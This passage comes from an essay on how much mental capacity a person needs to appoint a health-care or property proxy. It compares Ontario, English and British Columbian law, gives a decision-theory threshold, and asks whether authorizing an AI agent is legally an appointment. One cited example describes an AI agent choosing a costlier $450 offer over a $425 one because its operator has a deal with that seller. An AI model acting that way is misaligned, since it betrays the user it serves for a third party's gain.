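| About her own situation | That she may need him to decide | What kind of property she has and roughly what it is worth, and what she owes her dependants |
| About his powers | No separate requirement | That he can do anything with her property that she could do, except make a will, subject to any limits she sets |
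| About what could happen later | No separate requirement | That he must account for his dealings, that she may revoke the power while capable, and that her property may lose value if he manages it imprudently |

Suppose the woman with gangrene also wants her daughter to look after her money. Knowing that her daughter loves her is no longer enough. She must also have some idea of what her house and savings are worth, which she may have forgotten, and understand that even a loving daughter could misuse them. If she answers "She would never do that", the assessor has to find out whether she has considered the possibility and trusts her daughter anyway, or whether she cannot understand it.

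Still, the property power is valid even if the woman cannot manage her property when she signs it. She might know that she owns a house and some shares, and that her daughter could sell them badly, but be unable to work out for herself whether to sell them. Ontario's law distinguishes the capacity to appoint from the capacity to decide for both property and personal care, though the gap is narrower for property.

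An English judge, Mr Justice Hoffmann, recognized the same gap in *Re K (Enduring Powers of Attorney), In re F* (1988), which concerned enduring powers of attorney, then the English version of a durable power over property. He accepted that the principal should ordinarily understand four points: first, that the proxy will be able to take complete control of her affairs, if the document is so worded; second, that he will be able to do anything with her property that she could have done, again if the document is so worded; third, that his authority will continue if she is or becomes mentally incapable; and fourth, that she will then be unable to revoke it without the court's confirmation.

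These points are about the document and its effects. Unlike Ontario's list, they do not require her to know what she owns or to consider that the proxy might cheat her. *Patients and powers of attorney*, an article in a psychiatric journal, advised doctors that such a power could be valid even if the principal was already becoming incapable, as long as she could understand its nature and effect. Northern Irish doctors still use the four points. In a judgment published by Judiciary NI (2026), a doctor relied on them to conclude that someone had been able to make an enduring power in October 2024, even though it would need to be registered immediately. The law requires registration when the principal is becoming incapable, so the doctor was assessing someone whose ability to manage was already in question.

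In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) replaced enduring powers with lasting powers of attorney, which can cover either property or health and welfare. The Act applies one general test to all decisions. As the law firm Kingsley Napley (2022) summarizes it, a person lacks capacity if she cannot understand, retain or weigh the relevant information. The threshold for appointing a proxy therefore depends largely on which information the courts treat as relevant.

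Mr Justice Poole addressed this question in 2022, in a case about a man with a learning disability and chronic schizophrenia who had signed a lasting power of attorney for property in 2009, appointing his mother and brothers. According to Law Journals' *The Public Guardian v RI & ors* (2022), a person should at least understand what a lasting power is, why they want one, whom they are appointing and why, and what powers they are giving. The full list of relevant information in Mental Health Law Online's *The Public Guardian v RI* (2022) also includes the legal restrictions on those powers, when the proxies can use them, which assets they cover, the right to revoke the lasting power while the person has capacity, and the pros and cons.

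The law firm Hill Dickinson, in *Capacity to execute a Lasting Power of Attorney (LPA)*, expects the same principles to apply to powers over health and welfare, though it notes there is little case law. If so, England has no equivalent of Ontario's short test for care. The woman could explain whom she is appointing and why, but she would also have to remember the other information long enough to weigh it. She forgot the surgeon's explanation within minutes, so an assessor would need to give her the information in small pieces and see how much she could use.

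### Where British Columbia draws the line

British Columbia lets some people give a representative authority over their money on the easier test. An adult can make a standard representation agreement even if she cannot make a contract, manage her own health care or handle her routine finances. The Act requires the assessor to consider all relevant factors, such as whether she communicates a desire for help or for the help to stop, shows preferences and can express approval or disapproval of others, knows that the representative may make choices that affect her, and has a relationship of trust with the representative. A woman who speaks very little might satisfy several of these through how she behaves when her daughter enters the room.

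The representative can pay bills, receive a pension, buy food and services that the adult needs for her personal care, and make investments, subject to regulations. People might want an AI agent to do some of the same things for a relative with dementia. A low threshold for appointing a representative can therefore extend to decisions about money, provided that the law adds safeguards elsewhere.

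As a safeguard, an adult whose representative will handle her finances must usually name a second person as a monitor. She does not need a monitor if the representative is her spouse, the Public Guardian and Trustee, a trust company or a credit union, or if she names two or more representatives who must agree on everything. She would need one if her daughter were the only representative. If she doesn't name a monitor when the law requires one, the financial part of the agreement is invalid.

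A standard agreement also cannot authorize the representative to refuse health care that is necessary to preserve the adult's life, or to physically restrain the adult over her objection. So the daughter could consent to the amputation but could not refuse it if her mother would die without it. To give her daughter the power to refuse, the mother would have to make a wider agreement, and she must be capable of understanding that agreement's nature and consequences.

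The easier test does not cover every financial power. British Columbia has a separate law on enduring powers of attorney over property, and its list of what the adult must understand is much like Ontario's. According to *Here's how they do it in BC* (The Small Places, 2012), she must understand that her property may lose value if the proxy manages it imprudently and that he might misuse his authority. The post suggests that this may be a higher threshold than England's. A woman who could not pass British Columbia's test might still be able to let her daughter pay the bills under a standard agreement, with a monitor checking the accounts.

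## Why is less asked of those who appoint than of those who decide?

British Columbia's monitor is one reason to ask less of someone who appoints than of someone who decides. Other reasons concern ability, since choosing a person may be easier than choosing a treatment. Still others concern the harm done by mistakes. Accepting a bad appointment may do less harm than accepting a bad decision, and rejecting a good appointment may do more harm than rejecting a good decision. Each reason depends on an assumption that may hold for only some appointments.

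### Choosing a familiar person

Appointing might be easier than deciding, so people who cannot decide may still be able to appoint. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity*, a systematic review, describes a study in which researchers in Spain surveyed psychiatric patients and also tested whether they could consent to a complicated imaginary trial. Of the patients, 31% could not, but the researchers excluded none of them from the survey for lack of capacity, because joining a minimal-risk study takes much less understanding.

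This assumes that the woman with gangrene doesn't need to foresee what her proxy will do. But suppose she has two daughters, one who would never let a surgeon amputate her leg and another who would agree at once. Choosing between them comes close to deciding about the operation. She can still choose well if one daughter knows her much better than the other. If she trusts them equally and they differ only over surgery, choosing a proxy is hardly simpler than deciding about the operation herself.

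Her decades with her daughter also make the choice easier. The daughter has learned about her mother over the same years, and proxy consent relies on that knowledge too. *Beyond competence*, a paper on advance directives in dementia research, traces a representative's authority to the assumption that she knows what the patient would have decided. The paper doubts this assumption because people can't fully know each other's minds, especially in unusual situations, and relatives often misjudge each other's preferences. The mother therefore has better evidence that her daughter will try to do right by her than that her daughter will correctly guess her wishes about something as unusual as an amputation.

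A principal's long-held knowledge of a proxy can also be out of date. *Competency to Decide for Another* (2020) points out that spouses often appoint each other and that a proxy may become impaired after the appointment. A wife may remember her husband as the capable man he was at 60 and not notice that he is now as confused as she is. Setting a low threshold for the principal assumes that somebody will notice the proxy's impairment.

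### Duties and outside checks

A proxy usually has to follow one of two standards: substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided, or best interests, deciding what is best for the patient. *When advance directives clash with family consent*, a framework for end-of-life decisions in China and Korea, describes a proxy's authority as "representational and fiduciary". The proxy must act on the patient's known values and set aside her own preferences. If the daughter dreads caring for someone with one leg, she can't refuse the operation on that ground. Her mother doesn't have to foresee this risk and forbid it, because the duty already exists.

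A proxy's duties protect the patient better against a selfish proxy than against a mistaken one, and they do little unless somebody enforces them. Clinicians can do some of the enforcing, since they see both the patient and the decision. The same framework requires an ethics consultation when a proxy credibly departs from the patient's known values or is in conflict with the family. Courts can also intervene. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes how a court denied a request by Norah Harris' husband, her proxy. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed states to demand clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before anyone else refuses treatment for her.

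The law can accept a somewhat doubtful appointment if others can stop a bad decision later. But a court that can stop a reckless proxy can also stop a faithful one, and according to the paper on assisted feeding, few proxies have the experience and skill in arguing to overcome resistance from doctors and administrators. Outside checks probably also catch some mistakes more often than others. A surgeon will question a daughter who refuses a life-saving amputation for her mother, but may not question one who agrees to it, even if the mother would have hated the result.

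The patient can be a check on her own proxy. Appel finds the case for a low threshold especially compelling when the patient can revoke the appointment at any time and her disagreement ends the proxy's authority. But that second condition could defeat the purpose of the appointment. The woman thinks her foot is only bruised, so she may well protest if her daughter consents to surgery. Under that condition, her protest would end her daughter's authority just when the doctors needed a decision.

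### Who decides if nobody accepts her choice?

When a doctor finds that the woman cannot decide about the amputation, someone who understands it better can decide instead. A finding that she cannot appoint a proxy achieves much less, because it only changes which other person decides about her leg. The replacement might be the husband she left years ago or a guardian she has never met. Rejecting her choice of her daughter protects her only if the replacement is likely to serve her better.

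The Chinese and Korean framework assumes this is usually unlikely. It ranks a chosen proxy above the next of kin because the patient's choice is stronger evidence of what she wants than a family tie, and because letting her choose reduces conflicts of interest.

There is little evidence that patients with a chosen proxy get better care. *Decision-making capacity and communication about care of older people* covers 213 older people who had limited capacity before they died, 50 of whom had appointed a proxy in writing. According to their relatives, 67% of those with a proxy and 67% of those without one received care that matched their preferences. The relatives reported that 12% of those with a proxy did not, compared with 6% of those without one, but 12% of 50 is only about six people. Many people also appoint the relative who would have decided anyway, so the appointment changes little for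 them. Any benefit should show up among people who choose someone else, and an average over everyone could hide it.

Navin and colleagues think that a patient who can choose her surrogate has a moral right to do so, whether or not it leads to better care, and should have as much say in that choice as a patient with full capacity. Most healthy people pick someone they love and trust without studying the decisions that may come up, so it would be unfair to demand more of the woman with gangrene. On this view, she may choose her daughter even if her estranged husband is a retired surgeon who would make wiser decisions about her foot.

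This reason assumes that the patient's trust is really her own. The man who thinks his wife is poisoning him does trust the neighbour he appoints, but only because of a delusion. An aunt may appoint her nephew after he has spent weeks telling her that her daughter is after the house. Both choices are sincere, but the assessor still has to find out where the trust came from.

### What does a higher threshold mean?

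On a sliding scale, the test for deciding gets stricter as the danger grows. Appel traces this scale to Loren Roth, who proposed in 1977 that medical decisions could be sorted by risk. James Drane, and later Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, developed the idea.

On this scale, a woman might be competent to accept an amputation but not to refuse it, although she has to understand the same facts in both cases. That would make no sense if the test only measured her ability. It makes more sense if the test is also meant to protect her from harm, because a mistaken refusal could kill her.

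An assessor can make a test of capacity stricter by requiring more ability or by requiring more certainty that the patient has the ability. If he requires the woman to explain how gangrene spreads before she may appoint her daughter, she will fail however often he asks. If he wants more certainty, he can ask her again on a third day, or ask the nurses how she and her daughter get on, and she may well pass. An assessor who is worried about a particular appointment should therefore usually gather more evidence before he requires more ability.

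In practice, even very dangerous decisions don't always get a strict test. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* examined nine cases in the Netherlands. In one, a patient counted as competent even though a physician said she did not have all four of the usual abilities.

### Four kinds of appointment

Appel applies the sliding scale to the assessor's certainty and to how closely he looks. He leaves open which abilities the patient needs, so an assessor could combine his proposal with either Moye's test or Navin's. He sorts appointments into four categories, according to whom the new proxy would displace:

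| Category | The patient wants to appoint | Who loses authority | How strict the assessor should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person who would be her default surrogate anyway | Nobody | Least strict |
| 2 | Someone else, having never appointed a proxy before | The default surrogate, or a court where the law names no surrogate | Stricter, without placing an excessive burden on her |
| 3 | A new proxy, after an event such as a divorce | The proxy she chose earlier | Much stricter, unless the event explains the change well |
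| 4 | A new proxy, without any such event | The proxy she chose earlier | Strictest |

An appointment in the first category can still matter. In New York, for example, a chosen proxy has wider powers than a default surrogate over end-of-life decisions and certain procedures, and appointing one can avoid the delay of a court hearing.

In defense of the second category, Appel thinks it unlikely that a patient who never appointed anyone was content with the default. Most patients have probably never considered the question, and those who know the law on surrogates well enough to rely on it probably also know that they shouldn't.

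In the third category, much depends on the event. If the earlier proxy has died, the assessor can treat the case almost as if the patient had never appointed one. Some states automatically cancel a former spouse's appointment as proxy after a divorce. In the fourth category, Appel is unsure what to make of a patient who now prefers the person she once named as a backup. She thought him suitable but chose someone else for the main role.

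The woman with gangrene is in Appel's second category, because her daughter would displace the husband she never divorced. If she had divorced him and had no other children, she would be in the first. The divorce affects how closely a doctor examines her because it changes what happens if the doctor is wrong. Appel's categories are based on those consequences more than on how the patient came to her choice. The man with the delusion is also in the second category, although his appointment deserves far more suspicion than hers.

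### How sure should the assessor be?

Appel gives no formula for the certainty that each category requires, but elementary decision theory supplies one. Let *p* be the probability that the appointment is sound, meaning that the patient has the required abilities and that the choice is her own. Let *A* be the harm of honouring an unsound appointment and *R* the harm of refusing a sound one. Honouring does harm only if the appointment is unsound, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A*. Refusing does harm only if the appointment is sound, so its expected harm is *pR*. Honouring is the better choice when

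(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which is the same as *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the assessor should honour any appointment that is more likely sound than not. The following numbers are invented to show how the rule works in Appel's first and last categories:

| Category | *A* | *R* | Honour the appointment if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the default surrogate anyway | 1 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% |
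| 4: an unexplained replacement | 9 | 3 | 9/12 = 75% |

In the first category, *A* is small because the same person will decide, whatever the assessor concludes. *R* is larger because a refusal may put the patient through a court hearing or leave her proxy without powers he needs. In the fourth, accepting an unsound appointment removes someone she chose when she was well, while refusing a sound one leaves her with someone she no longer trusts. If the assessor thinks an appointment is 60% likely to be sound, he should honour it in the first category and refuse it in the fourth.

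The rule also shows where Appel's ranking can go wrong. Suppose a patient wants to replace her son as proxy because he has gradually stopped listening to her. No divorce or death explains the change, so her case is in the fourth category. But keeping him may do her great harm. If *R* is 12 instead of 3, the required probability falls from 75% to about 43%, and an appointment that is 60% likely to be sound should go ahead.

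Most reasons for a low threshold affect one of the two harms. A proxy's duties and the chance to challenge her reduce *A*, while an unsuitable default surrogate increases *R*. The patient's right to choose also increases *R*, though the violation of a right is hard to quantify.

High stakes need not make appointing harder, partly because the required probability depends only on the ratio of the harm of honouring a confused choice to the harm of overriding a sound one. The sliding scale for decisions assumes that the first harm grows faster than the second as a choice gets more dangerous. There is no general reason to expect this of appointments. Having the wrong person in charge and losing the right one are both worse when a patient may lose her leg or her life. If both harms grow tenfold, the required probability stays the same. Appointing a daughter to decide about an amputation may therefore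 require no more certainty than appointing her to decide about a flu vaccination.

The rule assumes that the assessor must answer now. He can often interview the patient again tomorrow and learn more, but gangrene limits how long he can wait.

### Why research may require more

The two kinds of mistake help explain why Kim and Appelbaum's 2006 test for appointing a research proxy is stricter than the clinical tests. Someone has to make the decision about the woman's foot, whereas enrolling her in a study is optional. MDedge reports that many studies offer participants no direct benefit and that some carry risk. An unsound appointment could therefore expose her to risk for other people's sake, while refusing a sound one may do her no medical harm. This makes *A* larger and *R* smaller, so the assessor needs to be more certain.

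That alone would not justify requiring more ability, as Kim and Appelbaum do by asking that the person understand research itself. But a woman who trusts her daughter to look after her has not necessarily trusted her to volunteer her for research that is not meant to help her. If she thinks everything a doctor proposes is treatment, she doesn't know what she is letting her daughter decide. Her own understanding also matters more here because the proxy's duties give less guidance. The best-interests standard would seem to rule out most studies that carry risk without benefit, and substituted judgment requires the daughter to guess how far her mother's generosity would go. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* concludes that neither standard fully captures a person's wishes, values and benefit.

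But refusing a sound appointment can do harm in research too. MDedge reports that many people with Alzheimer's disease want to take part in studies. Some hope to benefit themselves, others hope to help relatives who may be at risk of dementia, and some are purely altruistic. A strict test can frustrate these wishes. Where the law lets a relative enrol a patient without an appointment, a patient who fails the test may still be enrolled, but someone she did not choose will make the decision.

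### Can a patient give her authority away?

The philosopher Anthony Wrigley questions whether a patient can transfer her own authority to a proxy, which a low threshold may seem to take for granted. In *Proxy consent* (2007), he argues that a proxy's consent is really a paternalistic judgment about the patient's best interests. He therefore thinks that the lasting power of attorney in England's Mental Capacity Act creates only an advisor. This is wrong as a description of the law, because an attorney with the right powers may consent to treatment for someone else, as *Contentment is not consent* points out. But Wrigley's objection is about moral authority, which a statute cannot create just by granting a legal power.

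He develops the question in *Moral authority and proxy decision-making* (2014). A person has moral authority, in his sense, when her decision is enough to oblige others to respect it. A competent patient has this authority over her own treatment, so doctors must accept her refusal even if they think it foolish. On what Wrigley calls the "extension view", she can pass the same authority to a proxy for the time when she loses capacity. He objects with a dilemma:

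- If the proxy has less authority than the patient had, doctors have no equally strong duty to obey her and may overrule her for the patient's good.
- If the proxy has the same authority, she can also appoint a proxy of her own, because the patient could. A daughter could pass her mother's decisions to her husband, and he could pass them to his brother, until a man the mother never met decides about her leg.

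The mother might try to avoid this by writing "you and only you". Wrigley considers this restriction and a more general one, under which a proxy may decide about treatment but not about who decides. He answers that such a proxy has less than the patient's full authority, so doctors need some other reason to follow her decisions, such as her trustworthiness. He would prefer proxies to be advisors whose views doctors give great weight but need not follow.

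The best reply to Wrigley is that authority can cover fewer decisions without being weaker in the decisions it covers. If a woman lends her neighbour a key so he can feed her cat, other people must respect his right to enter, but he has no right to lend the key to his friends. The limit isn't arbitrary, because she set it. Likewise, a daughter who may not appoint a successor could still have full authority over the amputation. Wrigley needs a further argument to show that narrower authority must also be weaker.

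This reply works best for people who appoint a proxy while they can still make their own decisions, and Wrigley limits his 2014 article to them. But the woman with gangrene cannot make a valid decision about the amputation today, so it is hard to see how she could give her daughter the authority to make one.

In the mother's case, defenders of a low threshold do better to abandon the extension view and say that she has lost her authority over the medical question but kept a claim to choose who answers it. Similarly, a defendant who could not argue her own case may still choose her lawyer. This fits Navin's account, which bases the appointment on relationship and trust. On this view, the daughter is more than an advisor, because doctors should normally follow her decision. But she has less freedom than a competent patient, who may refuse an amputation for reasons that nobody else shares. If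 the daughter refuses it, she may have to show that her mother would have refused it too. That limit gives the doctors another reason to use an easy test for the appointment, since wrongly accepting it would not give the daughter unlimited power over her mother's life.

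## Does authorizing an AI agent count in law as appointing someone?

Under American law, authorizing an AI agent probably does not count as appointing someone. A woman who names her daughter as her proxy gives authority to another person, but if she sets up an AI agent, the law usually treats it as a tool and whatever it does as her own act. She therefore needs the capacity to do that act herself. The easier test for appointing a health care proxy does not apply, and the ordinary law of agency, the general rules about acting for others, has no easier test.

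### Who can act for another person

The leading summary of these rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). American courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute. It calls the delegate an "agent", and under its definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another person will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person also agrees. The delegate then owes her a duty of loyalty.

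An AI agent does not meet this definition because it is not a person. A company or a government is a person in law because it can hold rights and owe duties. At about the time the Restatement appeared, its Reporter, the law professor Deborah DeMott, explained in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program cannot be a principal or an "agent" because it cannot hold rights or have obligations.

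The definition also requires the delegate's agreement. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that a human delegate agrees to be under the principal's control, "unlike software". A dot may reply that it will take care of the phone bill, but this does not give it a duty that a court could enforce against it.

Health care law defines the delegate even more narrowly. The Uniform Law Commission's 2023 act requires a health care "agent" to be an "individual", meaning an adult or an emancipated minor (one the law treats as independent of his parents). The act also has a wider term, "person", which includes businesses, but does not use it to define "agent". So the woman with gangrene could not appoint a dot or OpenAI as her proxy.

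Ordinary agency law sets few requirements for the delegate and stricter ones for the principal. Under the Restatement, nearly any person can be a delegate. A 15-year-old boy can buy a sofa for his grandmother, and the contract binds her even though he could not have bound himself to it. But he could not normally be her health care proxy under the uniform act, which takes the reverse approach. It requires little of the patient, but her delegate must be an adult human being. These two features may be connected, since a legislature can more safely accept a confused patient's choice if it has first limited whom she can choose.

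### Software as the user's tool

If the software is not a delegate, the law has to treat someone else as acting when the software places an order. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, treats the user as the one who acts. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49 American states have adopted the act.

The Act calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to start an action or respond to messages without an individual reviewing what it does. That describes a dot fairly well when it works without asking for approval. The official comment describes such a program as a machine and a tool of its user, despite the name. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) calls the same label in a related model law "oxymoronic".

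The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* provides that two programs can make a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. The people who use the programs are the parties to the contract. According to the official comment, the law attributes an order to the buyer whether she types her name on an email, her employee types it for her, or her computer orders more goods when stock runs low.

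The drafters had in mind simple software that could act only within preset limits. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they left courts free to take such abilities into account. An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM argues that the law should go further and recognize sophisticated programs as legal agents of their users. Its author thinks this would protect both users and the people they deal with, because courts could draw on a well-developed body of law.

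The proposal is most attractive when software does something its user never wanted. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who authorizes $100 for a delivery. A human delegate who spends $150 without authority has to pay the extra $50 himself. On DeMott's view, by contrast, a malfunctioning program is like a faulty typewriter or fax machine, and its user cannot escape the consequences by saying it exceeded its authority. But calling the program a legal agent would not get the $50 back, because the program has no money. Somebody else would have to pay, and the law could make the company that runs the program pay without treating the program as a person.

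Courts have also been unsympathetic to people who try to deny responsibility for what their software does. South and colleagues describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The decision treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital services and held the airline responsible. That case concerned a large company and its own chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about a consumer whose AI agent buys the wrong thing.

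### The capacity that the user needs

Under section 3.04 of the Restatement, an individual has the capacity to be a principal if, when the delegate acts, she "would have capacity if acting in person". An older treatise gives the reason shortly after its section *General Rule As To Power To Be Principal*, explaining that a person cannot gain a power she lacks by acting through someone else. DeMott writes that the law "looks through" the delegate to the principal. For example, a 16-year-old boy who is too young to buy a car on credit cannot overcome that by sending an adult cousin to sign on his behalf.

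Ordinary agency law does not require less capacity to appoint an agent than to make the decision oneself. A woman who cannot understand a sale of shares cannot make the sale valid by asking her daughter to carry it out. A durable power of attorney may allow the daughter to sell them, but that power depends on statute.

Applied to the amputation, section 3.04 would defeat the purpose of having a proxy. The daughter's authority would depend on her mother's capacity when the daughter acts, and the daughter acts only because her mother cannot decide. Health care statutes depart from the ordinary rule by letting the proxy's authority continue after the patient loses capacity. Many also let a patient appoint a proxy for decisions she could not make even on the day she signs. The lower threshold is therefore an exception legislatures have made for particular kinds of appointment. Someone who wants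 to extend it to AI agents cannot rely on a general legal principle that delegating takes less understanding than deciding.

Whether an AI agent is a tool or something more makes little difference to this conclusion. An intermediate possibility is that the company running the software is the delegate, since the company is a legal person and the software is not. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which supplies AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites that case alongside the one about Air Canada.

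A consumer who made a similar claim about her dot would have to show that OpenAI had agreed to act on her behalf and under her control. OpenAI's terms of service could make that difficult. DeMott describes a case in which a website's sponsor was not the operator's principal, because their contract gave the sponsor no right to control what the operator published.

The user's capacity would matter in the same way on each view:

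| How the law might treat a dot that buys something | Who acts | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| As the user's tool | The user | Make the purchase validly herself |
| As the tool of a company that acts for the user | The company, on her behalf | Make the purchase validly herself |
| As a delegate in its own right, if the law changed | The dot, on her behalf | Make the purchase validly herself |

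The first row follows from treating the purchase as the user's own act, and the other two follow from section 3.04. Recognizing AI agents as legal agents would therefore not help a user who lacks capacity, unless a legislature also wrote a separate capacity test for appointing them, as legislatures have for health care proxies.

The views could still differ on when the user must have capacity. Section 3.04 requires it when the delegate acts. If the dot is only a tool, a court might instead require it when the user gave the instruction. The difference hardly matters if the dot buys a train ticket within a minute, but it could matter a great deal for a standing instruction to keep the kitchen stocked.

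### A piano for $9,000

Suppose the woman with gangrene has a dot that can buy things without asking her each time. She tells it to order a particular piano, which she thinks costs about $200. She no longer knows how much money she has. The dot orders the piano for $9,000 from a shop whose website accepts the order automatically.

The two programs can create a contract even though no human looked at the order. The woman is the buyer. The dot cannot be the buyer because it has no legal rights or obligations, and OpenAI is not buying a piano merely because it runs the software. If OpenAI were her delegate and the shop knew it was buying for her, the contract would still normally be between her and the shop.

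She may still be able to cancel the piano purchase. Under the electronic transactions law, an order isn't invalid just because it is electronic, but the rest of contract law still applies, including the rules on capacity. Her confusion should have the same effect as if she had clicked the button herself. In most American states, a contract made by someone whose mental impairment prevented her from understanding it is voidable, meaning it stands until she, or someone with authority over her affairs, cancels it. If she cancelled, she would normally have to return the piano. If a court had already placed her property under guardianship, the contract would usually be void from the start.

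Her right to cancel may depend on what the seller knew. American courts are less willing to undo a fair bargain if the seller had no reason to suspect a problem and can no longer be returned to its original position. English law favours the seller more strongly, because the contract normally binds the buyer unless the seller knew, or should have known, that she lacked capacity.

An AI agent makes a seller less likely to know that a buyer is confused. A salesman who heard her say the piano cost $200 would realize something was wrong, but the shop's website receives the correct model number, a delivery address and a valid card. By turning her confused request into an orderly purchase, the dot removes the signs of confusion that might have let her cancel it. Her conversation with the dot may be good evidence that she misunderstood the price, but the shop never saw it.

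If ChatGPT Wallet had shown her the piano and the total, and she had pressed her thumb to the phone, the thumbprint would be strong evidence of who approved the order, but not that she understood the total or could compare it with her savings.

The electronic transactions law gives buyers some relief for mistakes. A person who orders 11 lamps instead of one on a shop's automated website may be able to undo the order if the website gave her no chance to correct the mistake, she acts promptly, and she has not benefited from the order. This rule covers an individual's own error in dealing with another party's program, but it does not obviously cover an error that her own AI agent makes in dealing with the shop.

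The result would be different for groceries. Courts in common-law countries generally make a person without capacity pay a reasonable price for necessities she has received. This rule protects her as well as the shop, since shops might refuse to sell her food if they expected not to be paid. If an AI agent spends $60 a week on ordinary food for her, there may be little to undo.

A spending limit might have prevented the problem. A human delegate clearly instructed to spend no more than $500 would have had no actual authority to buy the piano. If she had led the shop to believe that he could buy it, the contract might still have bound her under the doctrine of apparent authority, but he would have been liable to her for the loss. On the tool view she has no such claim against the dot, so a limit protects her mainly if the card or the payment system enforces it. South and colleagues recommend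 enforcing limits this way because written instructions to an AI model can fail.

### Could a patient leave medical decisions to an AI agent?

The tool view gives an odd result in medicine. Suppose the woman tells her dot to deal with the hospital, and it sends the surgeon a message consenting to the amputation. If the dot is her tool, the consent is her own. But she cannot validly consent, because she cannot understand what the operation is for, and sending her consent through software does not make it valid. The surgeon still has no valid consent.

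She might instead write in an advance directive that her dot should make her medical decisions. The directive cannot appoint the dot under the uniform act, because only an individual can be her "agent". If it named nobody else, the hospital would turn to her default surrogate, who may be the husband she left years ago.

The sentence might still have some effect as an instruction, but the act's test for instructions is stricter than its test for appointing her daughter. "Do whatever my dot recommends" would be valid only if she understood the main risks and benefits, and it is hard to see how she could understand the risks and benefits of recommendations that have not been made yet. This is an inference from the act's definitions, but it suggests that current law may require more of a patient who relies on an AI agent than of one who relies on a relative.

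The uniform act does allow software a different role, because a patient counts as able to communicate a decision even if she needs "technological assistance" to do so. A woman who has lost her speech after a stroke could appoint her daughter by using an AI model to turn a few words or gestures into a clear sentence. But the choice would have to come from her. If the software suggested the daughter's name and she merely failed to object, an assessor would have no reason to think she had chosen anybody.

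Her daughter could use an AI agent too. A proxy who asks one to compare hospitals or summarize the surgeon's advice has not appointed a subagent, because the Restatement requires a subagent to be a person. She is using a tool, and she remains responsible for the decision. A patient who passes only the easier test can therefore still benefit from an AI agent's help, as long as a human proxy uses the agent and makes the decisions. For financial matters, the proxy need not always be human. British Columbia, for example, lets a trust company or a credit union act as a representative, and that company could use AI agents in its work while still owing the duties itself.

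### Proposals to borrow from agency law

Several scholars accept that an AI agent is not a legal agent but think agency law can still help. It has dealt for centuries with delegates who know more than their principals, must use their own judgment, and may be tempted to serve someone else.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines the law of agency with the economic theory of delegation. He imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is unclear which ways of making money the user has authorized, when the agent must report back or ask for consent, and how the user can monitor it and intervene. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling a delegate, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may work badly on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical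 and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

Kolt asks what the AI agent may do with the money once it has been told to invest. A court might first have to ask whether the user could validly have invested $100,000 in the venture himself. If he could not, a better system of reports and consent requests may only give him more decisions he is unable to make.

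Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They instead use it to identify harms to avoid, then look for ways to avoid them through engineering. For example, the interfaces between programs can restrict what an AI agent can order, and developers can train AI models to be loyal to the user. In an earlier paper, they describe a user who wants to buy something for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but picks the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human delegate who did this would breach his duty of loyalty.

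These measures would help a user with dementia as much as anyone, because they work whether or not she understands them. A proxy's duties likewise protect a patient who has never heard of them. Desai and Riedl's other remedy is for AI agents to explain their actions, both in advance and afterwards, so that the user can prevent or correct mistakes, but an explanation is of little use to someone who forgets it within minutes.

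South and colleagues propose digital credentials that would let a website, such as a shop's, check which AI agent it is dealing with, whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. The user could write her permissions in ordinary language. An AI model would translate them into precise rules, which she would then review and correct. The researchers acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, and that errors get harder to spot as the rules get longer. A user with impaired memory would presumably miss more of them.

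Their legal discussion covers apparent authority, the Air Canada case and the electronic transactions law, but does not mention the user's mental capacity. A credential could do more harm than good on this point, because a piano shop with cryptographic proof that the woman authorized the purchase would have had even less reason to suspect that she did not understand it. The credential could perhaps show that she is an adult, which will stay true, but her mental capacity differs from one task to another and can change between morning and afternoon.

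In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) discuss disputes between users and websites that exclude users' AI agents. Amazon's decision to block Muse is an example of such exclusion. Zhang and Xu define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use the privileges she already has in her account. She must be able to revoke this authority, and the AI agent may do only what she could do by hand. They favour barring websites from turning away a certified AI agent merely because it is automated. Certification would depend on requirements such as explicit authorization, security and auditable records.

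Limiting an AI agent to its user's account privileges looks much like section 3.04, since in both cases the delegate can do no more than the principal could. But account privileges are not the same as legal capacity. A bank's website may let a man with dementia transfer his life savings with two clicks, because nobody has told the bank about his illness. His account allows the transfer, but he may lack the capacity to make it validly. An AI agent that inherits everything his password allows inherits powers he should no longer use alone. Explicit authorization does not remove the problem, because he can explicitly authorize a transfer he does not understand.

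Blycha and colleagues come closest to addressing capacity. They point out that current technical systems can establish that someone authorized an AI agent, but not "whether that authority was validly granted". They propose a register that ties each AI agent to an identified person or organization, with legal rules in a form that software can check before the agent acts. They write mainly for businesses and governments, where authority often fails because an employee had no right to give it. Software can detect that defect by checking a list of who may approve what. No such list shows whether a woman who may have understood her finances last month still understands them today, so someone who can judge her capacity would have to speak to her.

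## Can a person know an AI agent as they know a chosen proxy?

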